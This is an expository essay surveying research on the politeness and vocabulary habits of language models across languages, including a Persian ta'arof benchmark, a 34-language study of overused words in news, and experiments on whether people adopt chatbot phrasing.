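Persian has a system of ritual courtesy, *ta'arof*, with no close English counterpart. People make offers that they expect the other person to decline, and decline offers that they mean to accept. For example, a taxi driver may refuse the fare, saying "be my guest". The passenger should insist on paying, several times if necessary, and it is a serious blunder to thank the driver and walk off.

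*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tests language models with 450 role-play situations on everyday topics. In the situations that called for ta'arof, five models responded appropriately 34% to 42% of the time. Among 33 people who also took the test, native Persian speakers scored 82%, people who grew up abroad with Persian as a family language 60%, and people with no Iranian background 42%.

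The models did about as well as the outsiders, or a little worse. English-influenced manners could explain this, but so could ignorance of the custom. A visitor from Japan, used to different elaborate courtesies, might fail the same test without any influence from English. Failing a test of one culture's ritual shows that a model hasn't learned the ritual, but is little evidence of which culture's habits it used instead.

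The main scores also come from situations described to the models in English. Results improved greatly when the prompts were in Persian, and the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 rose from about 37% to 69%. The models had learned more about ta'arof than they showed in English. Similarly, the models that scored Swedish subtitles were better at recognising natural phrasing when the English line was absent. The low scores therefore underestimate how well the models handle ta'arof for someone who writes to a chatbot in Persian.

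### Politeness that isn't English either

Many of the answers that broke the rules of ta'arof scored as polite on a standard automatic measure. So the models were often polite in a general sense but still wrong for Iran. That general politeness isn't simply English, because English speakers don't entirely share it.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared English responses by people and by models. They used the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's distinction between positive politeness, which builds rapport through things like compliments or shows of interest, and negative politeness, which avoids imposing by using hedges and indirect wording. The larger models reproduced the main human preferences when choosing from a limited set of phrases, but when writing freely they relied too much on negative politeness, even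 in situations that called for warmth. Human judges still tended to prefer the models' answers, which may explain why this pattern survives preference training.

Eom and Khandwekar's negotiations show some of the same habit. English-speaking buyers softened 44.9% of their face-threatening turns, mostly with negative politeness (39.6 points). In Korean, negative politeness was slightly lower, at 36.9%, and positive politeness was higher, at 14.6% compared with 5.3% in English. If hedging is Gemini's default, it didn't simply hedge more in Korean. The English-speaking sellers hardly softened anything, however, so the same model can be blunt or cautious depending on its role, and it is hard to identify a single assistant manner.

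A Japanese or Korean reader who finds a chatbot's refusal oddly worded may therefore be noticing something an English reader would notice too. The same is probably true of the Chinese reassurance. OpenAI began the investigation that led to the goblins because users found GPT-5.1 "oddly overfamiliar", and that description also fits offering to catch someone who has asked for help with a physics problem.

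Researchers can blame English pragmatics for a mismatch only if they find that the model behaves like English speakers and unlike speakers of the language it is writing. The Japanese study has American originals but concerns translation, and the Persian study has excellent scores from native speakers, but for a custom that English lacks. The Korean study tests the model in both Korean and English but has no human data in either language. Its listings come from CraigslistBargain, a collection of conversations in which English speakers haggled over the same kinds of goods, so the English half of the human data already exists. Nobody has yet had the same judge assess those conversations to find out whether human sellers also soften only 3.6% of their refusals.

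## The vocabulary of news writing in 34 languages

The Korean negotiations had no human data for comparison. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had human news writing for every language, from Afrikaans to Ukrainian. Juzek identified the individual words that a chat model overuses in each language and checked whether they express the same ideas across languages. The study also measured whether these words have become more common in published news since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

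### Finishing half a sentence

The sentences come from News Crawl, a collection of online newspaper text that researchers use to build translation systems. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut each one near the middle and gave the first half to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to continue. Juzek then compared the model's words with those the journalist had used to finish the sentence.

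Suppose the first half reads "On Tuesday the minister visited the villages along the flooded river and". The journalist continued with "promised 40 million euros for new dykes". The model has no information about what happened next, so it may write "emphasized the importance of cooperation between local authorities". The design therefore favours vague words, even though it matches the topic closely. The English results fit this pattern. Along with "emphasize", the content words whose counts rose most were "importance", "authority", "aim" and "health".

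A program reduced every word to its dictionary form, so that "emphasizing" counts as "emphasize". It then counted how many endings contained the word at least once in a window of 12 words. For a word that occurs in c of N endings, the share is

ℓ = (c + ½) / (N + 1)

The added half keeps the share above zero for words that never occur. The log prevalence ratio (LPR) compares the model's share with the human one:

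LPR = ln(ℓ_model / ℓ_human)

"Emphasize" occurred in 16 of the 100,000 human endings and in 5,180 of the model's:

ℓ_human = 16.5 / 100,001 = 0.000165

ℓ_model = 5,180.5 / 100,001 = 0.0518

LPR = ln(5,180.5 / 16.5) = ln(314) ≈ 5.75

The model therefore used the word in about 314 times as many endings as the journalists did. An LPR of 0 would mean equal use.

| English word | Human endings | Model endings | LPR |
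|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 6.74 |
| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 5.75 |
| revolutionize | 0 | 59 | 4.78 |
| captivated | 1 | 94 | 4.14 |
| introspective | 0 | 24 | 3.89 |
| importance | 68 | 2,684 | 3.67 |

Ranking words by a ratio favors rare ones. "Introspective" ranks above "importance", although the model used "importance" over a hundred times as often. The top of each list therefore consists mostly of words that people seldom write, and most of the later analysis relies on 20 such words per language.

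"Additionally" probably ranks first because of how the sentences were cut. The word occurs about 15 times per million words in English news as a whole, so the 1.2 million words in the human windows should contain about 18 cases. They contain none, most likely because writers put "Additionally" at the start of a sentence and the human texts are all second halves of sentences, whereas the model could begin a new sentence. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, acknowledge a similar problem with an earlier version of the method, which cut scientific abstracts in half.

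The Spanish list has a different fault. Six of its top ten entries are ordinary plurals, among them *empresas* ("companies"), *estudios* ("studies") and *equipos* ("teams"), each with a count of zero in the human text. Spanish journalists obviously write about companies, so the program evidently failed to file *empresas* under *empresa* in some of the model's text. Juzek warns of such errors in general, particularly for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Persian, and says that ideally someone would check the tagging by hand in each type of script.

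### The same ideas in many languages

Juzek used Google Translate to translate the 200 most overused content words in each language, then looked for ideas that were prominent in the English list.

| Idea | Languages (of 34) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs for "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" | 24 | German *betonen*, Finnish *korostaa*, Chinese *qiángdiào* |
| Nouns for "importance", "significance" or "priority" | 20 | Italian *importanza*, Estonian *olulisus*, Bulgarian *vazhnost* |
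| Adjectives for "innovative" or "groundbreaking" | 18 | Spanish *innovador*, Polish *innowacyjny*, Chinese *xiānjìn* ("advanced") |

English is one of the languages in every row. The "emphasize" row is the most impressive because its verbs are mostly native words from unrelated language families. The "innovative" row is weaker because 17 of its 18 languages use a form of the same Latin word, so a preference for one international term would explain nearly all of it. The matching was also generous, since French *marquer* ("mark") was counted as a verb of emphasis and German *modern* as a word for innovation.

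These counts have no baseline, so 24 out of 34 languages is hard to judge by itself. Nobody knows how many languages would have some verb for "announce" or some noun for "cooperation" in a list of 200 overused words.

A second test does have a baseline. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned to words so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. For each of the 20 most overused English words, Juzek found the closest match among the top 200 words of every other language, and the average similarity was 0.730. Random English words of the same parts of speech averaged 0.668 over 1,000 draws, and the probability of a result as high as 0.730 was 0.6%. Twenty common words that the model uses about as often as people do averaged 0.657.

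So the overlap in meaning is real but modest. The measure is also crude, since it rates "emphasize" as more similar to the Dutch *afwerken* ("to finish"), at 0.65, than to its Dutch equivalent *beklemtonen*, at 0.47. The random words matched the overused ones in part of speech but not in abstractness, and words like "revolutionize" and "personalize" may have close equivalents in more languages than an average verb does.

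Icelandic, Japanese, Korean, Kyrgyz, Marathi and Tamil appear in none of the three rows. Five of the six are Asian, while nearly every European language appears at least once. The model's habits might pass more easily into languages that resemble English, as Valentini and colleagues suggested for German and Spanish. But a word that journalists already use constantly can't have a high ratio, and verbs of emphasis may be common in Korean or Japanese reporting.

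### English habits or chatbot habits

Juzek connects the convergence with "shining through", Teich's term for interference, and offers several possible causes. The languages share one fine-tuning stage, English dominates the pretraining data, and the model's representations of different languages overlap. A preference learned from English feedback could then spread to words with similar meanings in other languages.

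A Finnish text full of *korostaa* ("emphasize") resembles the chat model's own English, so this isn't interference in the usual sense. English-speaking journalists hardly ever use "emphasize", so such a text is no closer to English news than to Finnish news. The model overuses the word in English too, so under the control that separates English influence from assistant style in the other experiments, the overuse clearly counts as assistant style.

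Juzek and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which such habits arise. They took 42,000 English abstracts from the medical database PubMed, all from before ChatGPT, and had six families of open models write the second halves. Each family includes a base model and a fine-tuned version. For each word they calculated

shift = min(tuned − human, tuned − base) − max(0, base − human)

where each term is the share of 50-word windows that contain the word. If a word occurs in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the tuned model's, the shift is min(10, 8) − 2 = 6 points. The formula gives credit to fine-tuning only for overuse that the base model didn't already show.

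| Word | Overuse in tuned models (points) | Part that arose after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| additionally | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| highlight | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| crucial | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| finding | 8.0 | 5.5 |

Nearly all the overuse of "highlight" and "crucial" comes from fine-tuning, but base models already overused "suggest" by 9.6 points, compared with 9.3 for tuned models. In five of the six families, the tuned version was closer to human writing overall, but in four of those the base version was closer when the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Fine-tuning seems to move a model's grammatical words closer to human usage but some content words further from it.

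The comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, because the tuned models had both. It also covers only science writing in English, but other work found a difference in the same direction. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) cites experiments in which an untuned Llama was much closer to human writing than the tuned version. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* describes earlier tests in English and Czech in which base models generally imitated human style better than tuned ones, and the models did better in English than in Czech. In those tests, the models' departures from human style varied by model and genre, so there is no single "AI language".

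Juzek's checks on other models support this last point. On English sentences, the ranking of overused words from GPT-4.1-mini agreed well with the ranking from Anthropic's Claude Haiku (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order) but poorly with the one from Google's Gemini (0.46). Different random samples of sentences for the same GPT model gave 0.96, so chance doesn't explain the gap. All three companies train on much of the same English web text, so Gemini should agree better if that text were the source of the preferences. The low figure fits the view that each company's later training creates its own preferences. But it covers some 3,000 words, so Gemini could share the preference for "emphasize" and still differ on most of the others. The lists for the other 33 languages come only from GPT, so the convergence has been found in just one family of models so far.

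Korean journal abstracts provide a further test because their favourite words changed within two years. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* reports that *giyeohada* ("contribute") and *gangjohada* ("emphasize") peaked in 2024 and 2025 and then declined, while *sisahada* ("suggest") kept rising and appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, against an expected 5.3%. In trials, a 2024 model from OpenAI used *giyeohada* in 77% of the abstracts it drafted, and one from the Korean company LG used it in 72%. Models from 2026 tended to use the newer words instead. English hardly changed in that time, which suggests that the turnover came from how developers trained each generation of models. However, the study tested only five models, and it describes the pattern as consistent with a training effect, not as proof of one.

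The Korean words also aren't translations of the English ones, apart from "emphasize". Most are verbs of Chinese origin typical of formal writing, while plain native expressions such as *araboda* ("look into") fell to a quarter of their expected frequency. A model that learned from its raters to sound careful might choose "underscore" in English and a Chinese-derived verb in Korean without translating from English.

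Someone could settle the matter for news by running the half-sentence test on the base and tuned versions of one open model in German or Finnish. Overuse of *betonen* in both versions would point to pretraining, while overuse in only the tuned version would point to fine-tuning. A model tuned only on conversations by German speakers would show whether the preference depends on English feedback.

### The change in published news

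Juzek next counted how often the 20 words that the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. The sample had up to three million lines per language and year, 7.1 billion tokens in all. For comparison, Juzek also counted 20 words per language that the model and the journalists used equally often. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, the overused words became 15.1% more frequent on average, while the comparison words became 4.5% less frequent. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight.

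| Language | Change in the 20 overused words |
|---|---|
| Romanian | +88.9% |
| German | +70.8% |
| Czech | +49.7% |
| English | +25.5% |
| Average of 34 languages | +15.1% |
| Korean | −22.2% |
| Japanese | −29.9% |
| Persian | −33.2% |

The change is statistically significant in all 34 languages, including those where it is the opposite of what was predicted. With millions of sentences, even trivial differences are significant, so the number of languages that show a rise is better evidence than the significance levels.

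The average depends on the choice of words but doesn't disappear. It is 9.9% with 50 words per language instead of 20. When Juzek dropped words that never occurred in the human endings, which should remove errors like *empresas*, the average was 13.8%, and stricter cut-offs gave 10.2% and 11.5%. The model is newer than the news it is supposed to have influenced, but its English word list correlated at 0.86 to 0.96 with those of four older GPT models.

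The data for ten languages go back to 2012. Juzek tracked words for emphasis, importance, and care or rigour, and on average their use stayed fairly level until 2022 and then rose considerably. Some had already been rising slowly, which suggests that models may amplify existing trends. Juzek chose the words from the top-200 lists, including doubtful ones such as French *rigide* ("rigid") under care and rigour.

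Percentages make the change look larger than it would seem to a reader. The frequency of "emphasize" in English news rose 43%, from 17.9 to 25.7 occurrences per million words. That is one more occurrence in about 129,000 words, or some 260 articles of 500 words.

### Machine-written articles or changed habits

Such a small increase doesn't require journalists to have changed how they write. A few articles drafted by a model would be enough, because models use these words so much more often. If a share s of the news comes from a model, then

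new frequency = (1 − s) × old frequency + s × model's frequency

"Emphasize" occurred in 5,180 of the model's endings, which total 1.2 million words, a rate of about 4,317 per million. The share needed is therefore (25.7 − 17.9) / (4,317 − 17.9), or 0.2%.

| Word | News, 2020–2021 (per million) | News, 2023–2024 | Model's endings | Share of model text that would explain the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
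| emphasize | 17.9 | 25.7 | 4,317 | 0.2% |
| importance | 39.9 | 44.1 | 2,237 | 0.2% |
| captivated | 1.4 | 2.3 | 78 | 1.3% |
| additionally | 15.2 | 22.6 | 351 | 2.2% |

The shares would be equal if the model wrote whole articles the way it finishes half-sentences. It surely doesn't, and a chatbot given the facts of a story probably uses "emphasize" far less often. But even if chatbots used the word a tenth as often in real articles, they would need to write only about 2% of the news to account for the whole rise.

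Newspapers now publish more machine-written text than that. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*) ran the commercial detector Pangram over 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online in the summer of 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as partly AI-generated. The combined share was 8.0% for English articles and 31.0% for articles in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation is unlikely to explain the higher share, because the detector's scores fell on average when the researchers machine-translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram staff co-wrote the study, and its articles are a year newer than the news Juzek counted. Still, a share of 2% by 2024 looks entirely possible. In Austria, Zechner and Yudytska saw the dashes in the free newspaper *Heute* multiply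 that year.

Large newspapers seem to use language models less. Russell and colleagues found AI text in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% at smaller ones. This fits *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), which compared models with the *New York Times* and found that the newspaper's English had changed little over the period studied. If journalists everywhere were absorbing chatbot vocabulary from what they read, the *Times* should show it too. But the study measured the variety of grammar and words, so a 40% rise in the use of "emphasize" could leave its results almost unchanged.

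Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, found that combination in a wider sample. They compared about 9.4 million words of English-language news from 2018 with the same amount from 2024. Words typical of language models rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text, a change about seven times as large as the difference between random halves of one year's articles. Of three measures of lexical variety, two hardly changed and the third rose. They assumed that professional newsrooms publish little machine-written text, so the main cause would be indirect influence on writers. The American audit makes that assumption doubtful. Their word list also comes from biomedical abstracts, and news writing may have changed for other reasons over the six years.

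Word counts alone can't separate an article drafted by a model from one whose writer has picked up a model's phrases, and only experiments on people can show whether writers do pick them up. Counting the overused words in each article would help a little. If a few articles contain many of them and the rest contain none, machine drafting is the likelier source, while a thin spread over all articles would suggest that writers' habits have changed. News Crawl doesn't allow this, because its sentences are in random order with no record of where they came from.

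Without the missing records, it is also impossible to check whether the same newspapers appear in both periods. The mix of websites in News Crawl varies from year to year. If the German part gained a few business sites or publishers of press releases after 2022, *innovativ* would become more common even without any influence from chatbots. The comparison words only partly guard against this, because they aren't necessarily business words. The starting period is also a problem, because news in 2020 and 2021 was full of the pandemic. "Captivated" rose by 71%, and some of that rise may be due to the return of concerts and sport. The series back to 2012 reduces this concern for the words it covers. Counting the same outlets in every year, as Zechner and Yudytska did in Austria, would remove most of the doubt about sources.

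The falls in Persian, Japanese and Korean probably come more from the data than from how journalists write. For Korean, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* offers three reasons why news and journal abstracts might diverge. The two typically use different words, reporters rarely pass their articles through a chatbot, and the change in Korean abstracts began only in the second half of 2024, a year after the English abstracts of the same articles had changed. The timing is the best supported reason and explains why Korean news up to 2024 would show no rise. It doesn't explain a fall of 22%, which is more plausibly due to a change in the websites behind the Korean data or mistakes in splitting Korean words.

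## Whether readers and users take up the models' phrasing

The rise of "emphasize" in the news could come from articles drafted by chatbots or from journalists who have picked up vocabulary from chatbots. Spontaneous speech helps to separate the two explanations because chatbots don't draft it. Experiments separate them better because the researcher controls which phrasing each participant sees. Both kinds of evidence now exist, but most of it concerns English words used by English speakers. The little evidence on grammar comes mainly from people learning a foreign language.

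### Structural priming

People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, which psycholinguists call structural priming. Someone who has just heard "The referee was punched by one of the fans" is more likely to describe the next picture with a passive sentence, even if the picture has nothing to do with sport.

Resende and Way (2021), in *Can Google Translate Rewire Your L2 English Processing?*, trace the first laboratory test to Bock, whose participants listened to a sentence and then described an image. They tended to repeat the active or passive voice they had heard, and also the word order of "sold an undercover agent some cocaine" or "sold some cocaine to an undercover agent". The effect did not depend on the sentence and the image having similar content, so Bock attributed it to implicit learning, in which processing a structure makes it easier to produce again without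 the speaker noticing.

Rare structures prime more strongly than common ones. About 88% of English sentences are active, so one more active sentence has little priming effect, while a passive has a clear one. By the same logic, an unusual English-style construction in a chatbot's German should prime readers more strongly than a subject-first sentence, which is common in German.

Priming also works between languages. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment by Loebell and Bock (2003) with 48 German–English bilinguals. German offers much the same choice as English between "sent his friend a letter" and "sent a letter to his friend". Hearing one version in English made the bilinguals more likely to use its counterpart in German, and vice versa. Both effects were small but statistically significant. Kotzochampou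 and Chondrogianni (2022) found that 25 Greek–English bilinguals produced more English passives after Greek ones.

English can influence a bilingual's German even without exposure to chatbots, so a German programmer who reads English documentation all day is a poor subject for measuring how a model's German affects people.

Priming between languages seems to have limits. Hopp and Jackson (2023), in *Asymmetrical effects of cross-linguistic structural priming on cross-linguistic influence in L2 learners*, tested German learners of English, one group of adolescents and one of more proficient adults. Priming increased the use of word orders that are grammatical in both languages, but not of dispreferred or ungrammatical ones. The effect lasted longer in the proficient learners. If chatbot text works the same way, it should make German writers use some correct patterns more often, but not plainly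 foreign ones. However, Turkish–German bilinguals read an ungrammatical German comparative faster after a Turkish sentence with the same structure. The comparative was built like English "more comfortable", whereas standard German adds an ending, as in *komfortabler*.

Computers can prime people as well. Resende and Way cite a game in which participants and a computer took turns describing pictures. The participants adopted the computer's choice between phrases like "a purple circle" and "a circle that is purple".

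### Learners who rely on machine output

Resende and Way surveyed 90 Brazilian speakers of English and found that they use Google Translate to help them speak and to learn vocabulary. They then ran a priming experiment in which 32 Brazilians described images in English before and after using Google Translate on Portuguese sentences. Portuguese expresses the relation between a book and its cover with a preposition (*a capa do livro*, "the cover of the book"), while English also allows "the book cover". After using Google Translate, the participants tended to reuse the structure they had seen in its output, even if it wasn't the one they preferred.

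Here the machine moved learners away from their native language's pattern and towards an English one they found difficult. Priming works for both good and bad style, so learners of German will pick up English-like word order from a system that produces it, just as they would pick up idiomatic word order.

Shaitarova's University of Zurich thesis, *Generated Text as a Locus of Language Contact* (2025), studies both generated text and its readers. The first part compares machine translations and free writing by language models with human translations and human originals, in English and German. Generated text differed significantly from human text in lexical diversity, lexical density (the share of content words) and how monotonous its syntax was. Shaitarova had already examined the syntax, vocabulary and anglicisms of machine-translated German in *Machine vs. Human* (2023, with Göhring and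 Volk), and ChatGPT's English and German in *Tracing Linguistic Footprints of ChatGPT Across Tasks, Domains and Personas* (2024, with Bauer and others). According to the University of Zurich's *Interview about impact of GenAI on natural language*, the top significant differences are in trivial features such as word length and punctuation. The overused dashes in Austrian news were likewise better evidence of machine writing than of English influence.

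In the second part, psycholinguistic experiments showed that exposure to machine-generated text influences people's choice of sentence structure. The priming was strong among learners of German and persisted across translation and production tasks, though this is weaker evidence of a lasting effect than persistence over weeks would be. The result also supports English influence only if the learners reused a structure that models overuse because of English, which would not be the case for an ordinary German passive copied from a machine translation.

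Chatbot phrasing probably affects learners more than native speakers, partly because learners have less previous experience with the language. Suppose a learner has read two million words of German and a native speaker has read or heard 200 million. If each reads 200,000 words of chatbot German in a year, the learner's experience grows by a tenth and the native speaker's by a thousandth.

Learners also have weaker preferences between two correct alternatives, and Resende and Way point out that the structures of their native language compete with those of the new one while they speak. Seeing a finished sentence on the screen decides which structure they use. The Brazilian survey suggests that many learners also treat the output as a model to imitate. A native speaker who finds a chatbot's sentence odd will more often blame the chatbot.

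A strong effect on learners could still matter for a language as a whole. German, for example, has many second-language speakers, who write e-mails and reports that native speakers read. But the learners' results are not a reliable forecast for people who grew up with German. In the Zurich interview, Shaitarova says it may be impossible to establish whether exposure to generative AI reshapes human language, though she considers a feedback loop a real possibility and worth studying on a larger scale.

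### "Delve" in podcasts

The largest study of native speakers concerns English. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, revised July 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for words typical of ChatGPT in spontaneous speech. They started with 1.4 million podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They used one program to remove episodes without a real exchange between at least two speakers, and another, which they had trained on human ratings, to remove conversations that sounded scripted. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

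To identify words typical of OpenAI's models, the researchers had the models revise texts written before ChatGPT and compared the revisions with the originals. "Delve" ranked first. When GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold.

A rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have happened anyway, so the researchers needed an estimate of how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT. They used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison word out of real ones:

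1. Count the share of episodes each month that contain "delve".
2. Exclude the 20 words closest to it in meaning, which speakers might drop in its favour, and all words that OpenAI's models clearly overuse or avoid.
3. From the rest, take the 100 words whose use was most similar to that of "delve" in the six years before the release.
4. Find the weighted average of these words that follows "delve" most closely over those six years.
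5. Continue the same average after the release and compare it with the actual use of "delve".

In an invented example, "delve" occurs in 2% of episodes before the release, word A in 1.5% and word B in 3%. Two-thirds of A's rate plus one-third of B's is 1 + 1 = 2%, which matches the rate for "delve". After the release, A rises to 1.8% and B stays at 3%, so the same weighted average predicts 1.2 + 1 = 2.2% for "delve". If the actual rate is 3.3%, "delve" is 50% above the prediction.

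The results depend on the type of podcast and on the date:

| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after release, compared with prediction | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

Sports podcasts showed a slight fall (−7%) in the earlier period. The order makes sense if ChatGPT is the cause, because people who talk about technology for a living probably used it most. For science and technology, the researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 comparison words in place of "delve". None departed as far from its prediction as "delve" did, so the probability of a chance result is 1 in 101, the lowest this test can give. The evidence is weaker for business, where the probability is 4%, and for education, where it is 6%.

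"Delve" is an extreme case, so Yakura and colleagues ran the analysis on 3,535 words. Of the 36 that OpenAI's models overuse most, 28 became more common in speech than predicted, 13 of them clearly. Eight became less common than predicted, two clearly. On average, use of these 36 words began to grow about 7% a year faster than before. When the researchers repeated the analysis using 28 earlier months as false release dates for ChatGPT, the effect disappeared. The timing therefore points to ChatGPT rather than a longer trend, which Juzek's news data did not fully rule out. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

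The later fall of "delve" is harder to explain. It began around mid-2024, when people were starting to recognise the word as a sign of ChatGPT and OpenAI was replacing GPT-3.5 with a model that used it less. GPT-5 uses it less than people do. Speakers may have avoided the word, or they may have stopped hearing it. Avoidance fits the mixed sample better, because "delve" had barely risen there and then dropped by a third, to below its normal level. But the predictions become less reliable the further they extend beyond the release, and the uncertainty interval for that drop is −57% to −7%. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have kept their gains.

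These findings concern English words spoken in English, so they give no direct evidence that English structures are entering German or Japanese through chatbots. The method would also need changes to detect such structures. Counting the share of episodes that contain "delve" is useful because most don't, but practically every German episode has a sentence that begins with its subject. A study of word order would have to measure the share of sentences with a given order. It would also have a smaller pool of comparisons, because a language has thousands of words but far fewer constructions that a program can count reliably.

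### Twelve rounds with a chatbot

Podcasts can't show whether a speaker picked up a word from a chatbot, a colleague's e-mail or another podcast. Yakura and colleagues therefore also ran a preregistered experiment. They recruited 500 people online, most of them native English speakers, and kept 496 after excluding participants with colour-vision deficiencies.

Each participant played a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant chose the matching one and then described it aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which word to use from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", "fix" or "repair", and "glossy" or "shiny". They randomly assigned participants to one version or the other, and participants heard each word four times in 12 rounds.

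| Stage | Used or chose the chatbot's word | Used or chose the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures during the game | 61% | 17% |
| Describing new pictures after three minutes of unrelated puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Choosing between the two words directly | 63% | 37% |

In the first two rows, people could use both words or neither. Only 15 of the 496 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, and most of those attributed it to regional or stylistic variation.

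Random assignment makes the cause clear, and the small change between the first two rows shows that people weren't just repeating the last sentence they had heard. But the test came minutes after the game and asked participants to describe pictures for a future player. Someone who has just seen "mug" work in such a game has a good reason to say "mug" again. The direct choice, which gives no such reason, produced a weaker preference (63% where chance is 50%). Yakura and colleagues note that the effect is comparable in size to those found between human speakers. A chatbot therefore need not be especially persuasive, but its influence could differ from a person's because millions of people talk to the same few models.

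### The same suggestions for Indian and American writers

When people write with a chatbot's help, its words go straight into their text. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans complete four short writing tasks in English: essays about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an e-mail asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Of these, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

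GPT-4o's suggestions reflected Western culture more than Indian culture. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians still accepted a larger share of the suggestions than Americans did (25% against 19%), and the model's words made up more of their text (53% against 42%). Indians also edited the suggestions in slightly more of their tasks.

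| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program identified the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, e-mails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The similarity score compares embeddings, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The e-mail result is the most striking, because the program could hardly tell the two groups apart. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 36 of the 65 people with suggestions, or 55%. The e-mails contained no festivals or dishes to give the writers away. Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely corrected the Indian participants' grammar. Errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, so grammar correction can't be the main reason.

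Some convergence is almost inevitable when a single model writes half of everybody's text, so Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who did not. Suggestions moved the Indians' texts towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' texts towards the Indians' natural style by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the larger shift towards American style is what one would expect from a model that defaults to American culture.

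For example, one Indian writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and firecrackers. Another, writing with a model's suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". This wording resembles ChatGPT's reassuring Chinese more than a calque. The English is correct, and a reader would have trouble saying which phrase is foreign.

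The experiment shows that the suggestions influenced the texts, but it can't show whether they changed how the participants write. The Indian participants didn't write a fifth text with the suggestions switched off, so their e-mails may have sounded American only because an American-sounding program wrote half of them. The participants also wrote in English throughout. A similar test with Korean or German writers, and suggestions in their own languages, would address the question of English influence much more directly.

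### English in German before chatbots

German had taken in English phrases from films, advertising and translated books for decades before ChatGPT. The most notorious is *Sinn machen*, a copy of "to make sense", which overtook the older *Sinn ergeben* ("to yield sense") in frequency in the mid-to-late 1980s and has stayed in use despite purists' objections. Similarly, *in 2026*, which follows English, is replacing *im Jahr 2026* ("in the year 2026").

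Through translated texts, English can influence the language of people who don't know any English. In *A tentative typology of translation-induced language change*, Kranich, Becher and Höder call this language contact through translation and say that the major works on language contact have largely neglected it. Their cases include present-day English and German. Shaitarova's framework, "Language Contact Through Generated Text", extends the idea by treating the output of translation systems and chatbots as a form of contact in its own right. The framework is useful because it directs attention to the questions linguists ask about translated books: who reads the text, how much of it they read, and how highly they regard it. It doesn't by itself predict how large the effect will be.

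Experience with translated books suggests that the size of any effect on readers' own language will be hard to measure. Germans had been reading translated English novels for generations when *Assessing the impact of translations on English-German language contact* (2011), a paper mainly about methods, described the influence of English on German through translation as a topic of continuing research. They also learned English at school and heard English songs, so a phrase such as *Sinn machen* could have come by any of these routes, and chatbots add another.

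Chatbots also differ from dubbed films and translated novels in ways that could make their phrasing both more and less likely to spread. A chatbot answers each user's own questions and drafts text for them, and much of its wording ends up in documents that other people read. On the other hand, a translated novel stays the same, while a chatbot's habits can vanish with the next model. This happened with "delve" and seems to be happening with the Korean verb for "contribute" in journal abstracts. Individual words may therefore disappear before readers adopt them. A habit that persists across generations of models, such as overly literal phrasing, has more time to influence readers.

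### What would count as a lasting change

To show that people have taken up the models' phrasing, a change would have to appear in language they certainly produced themselves, such as unscripted speech or handwritten school exams. A higher frequency in published text isn't enough, as the news figures showed. The change should also be in which of several alternatives people choose. The count of *Sinn machen* rises whenever people talk more about what makes sense, but its share of all uses of *Sinn machen* and *Sinn ergeben* rises only if speakers are replacing *Sinn ergeben* with it.

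*Sinn machen* was well established long before 2022, so a further rise now would be weak evidence that people are picking it up from models. The best evidence would come from constructions whose use was flat for years before spreading after 2022, and that models overuse in German but not in English. Direct contact with English could still explain the spread, but it would be a poor explanation if people who use chatbots in German but rarely read English changed their phrasing as much as those who read English daily.

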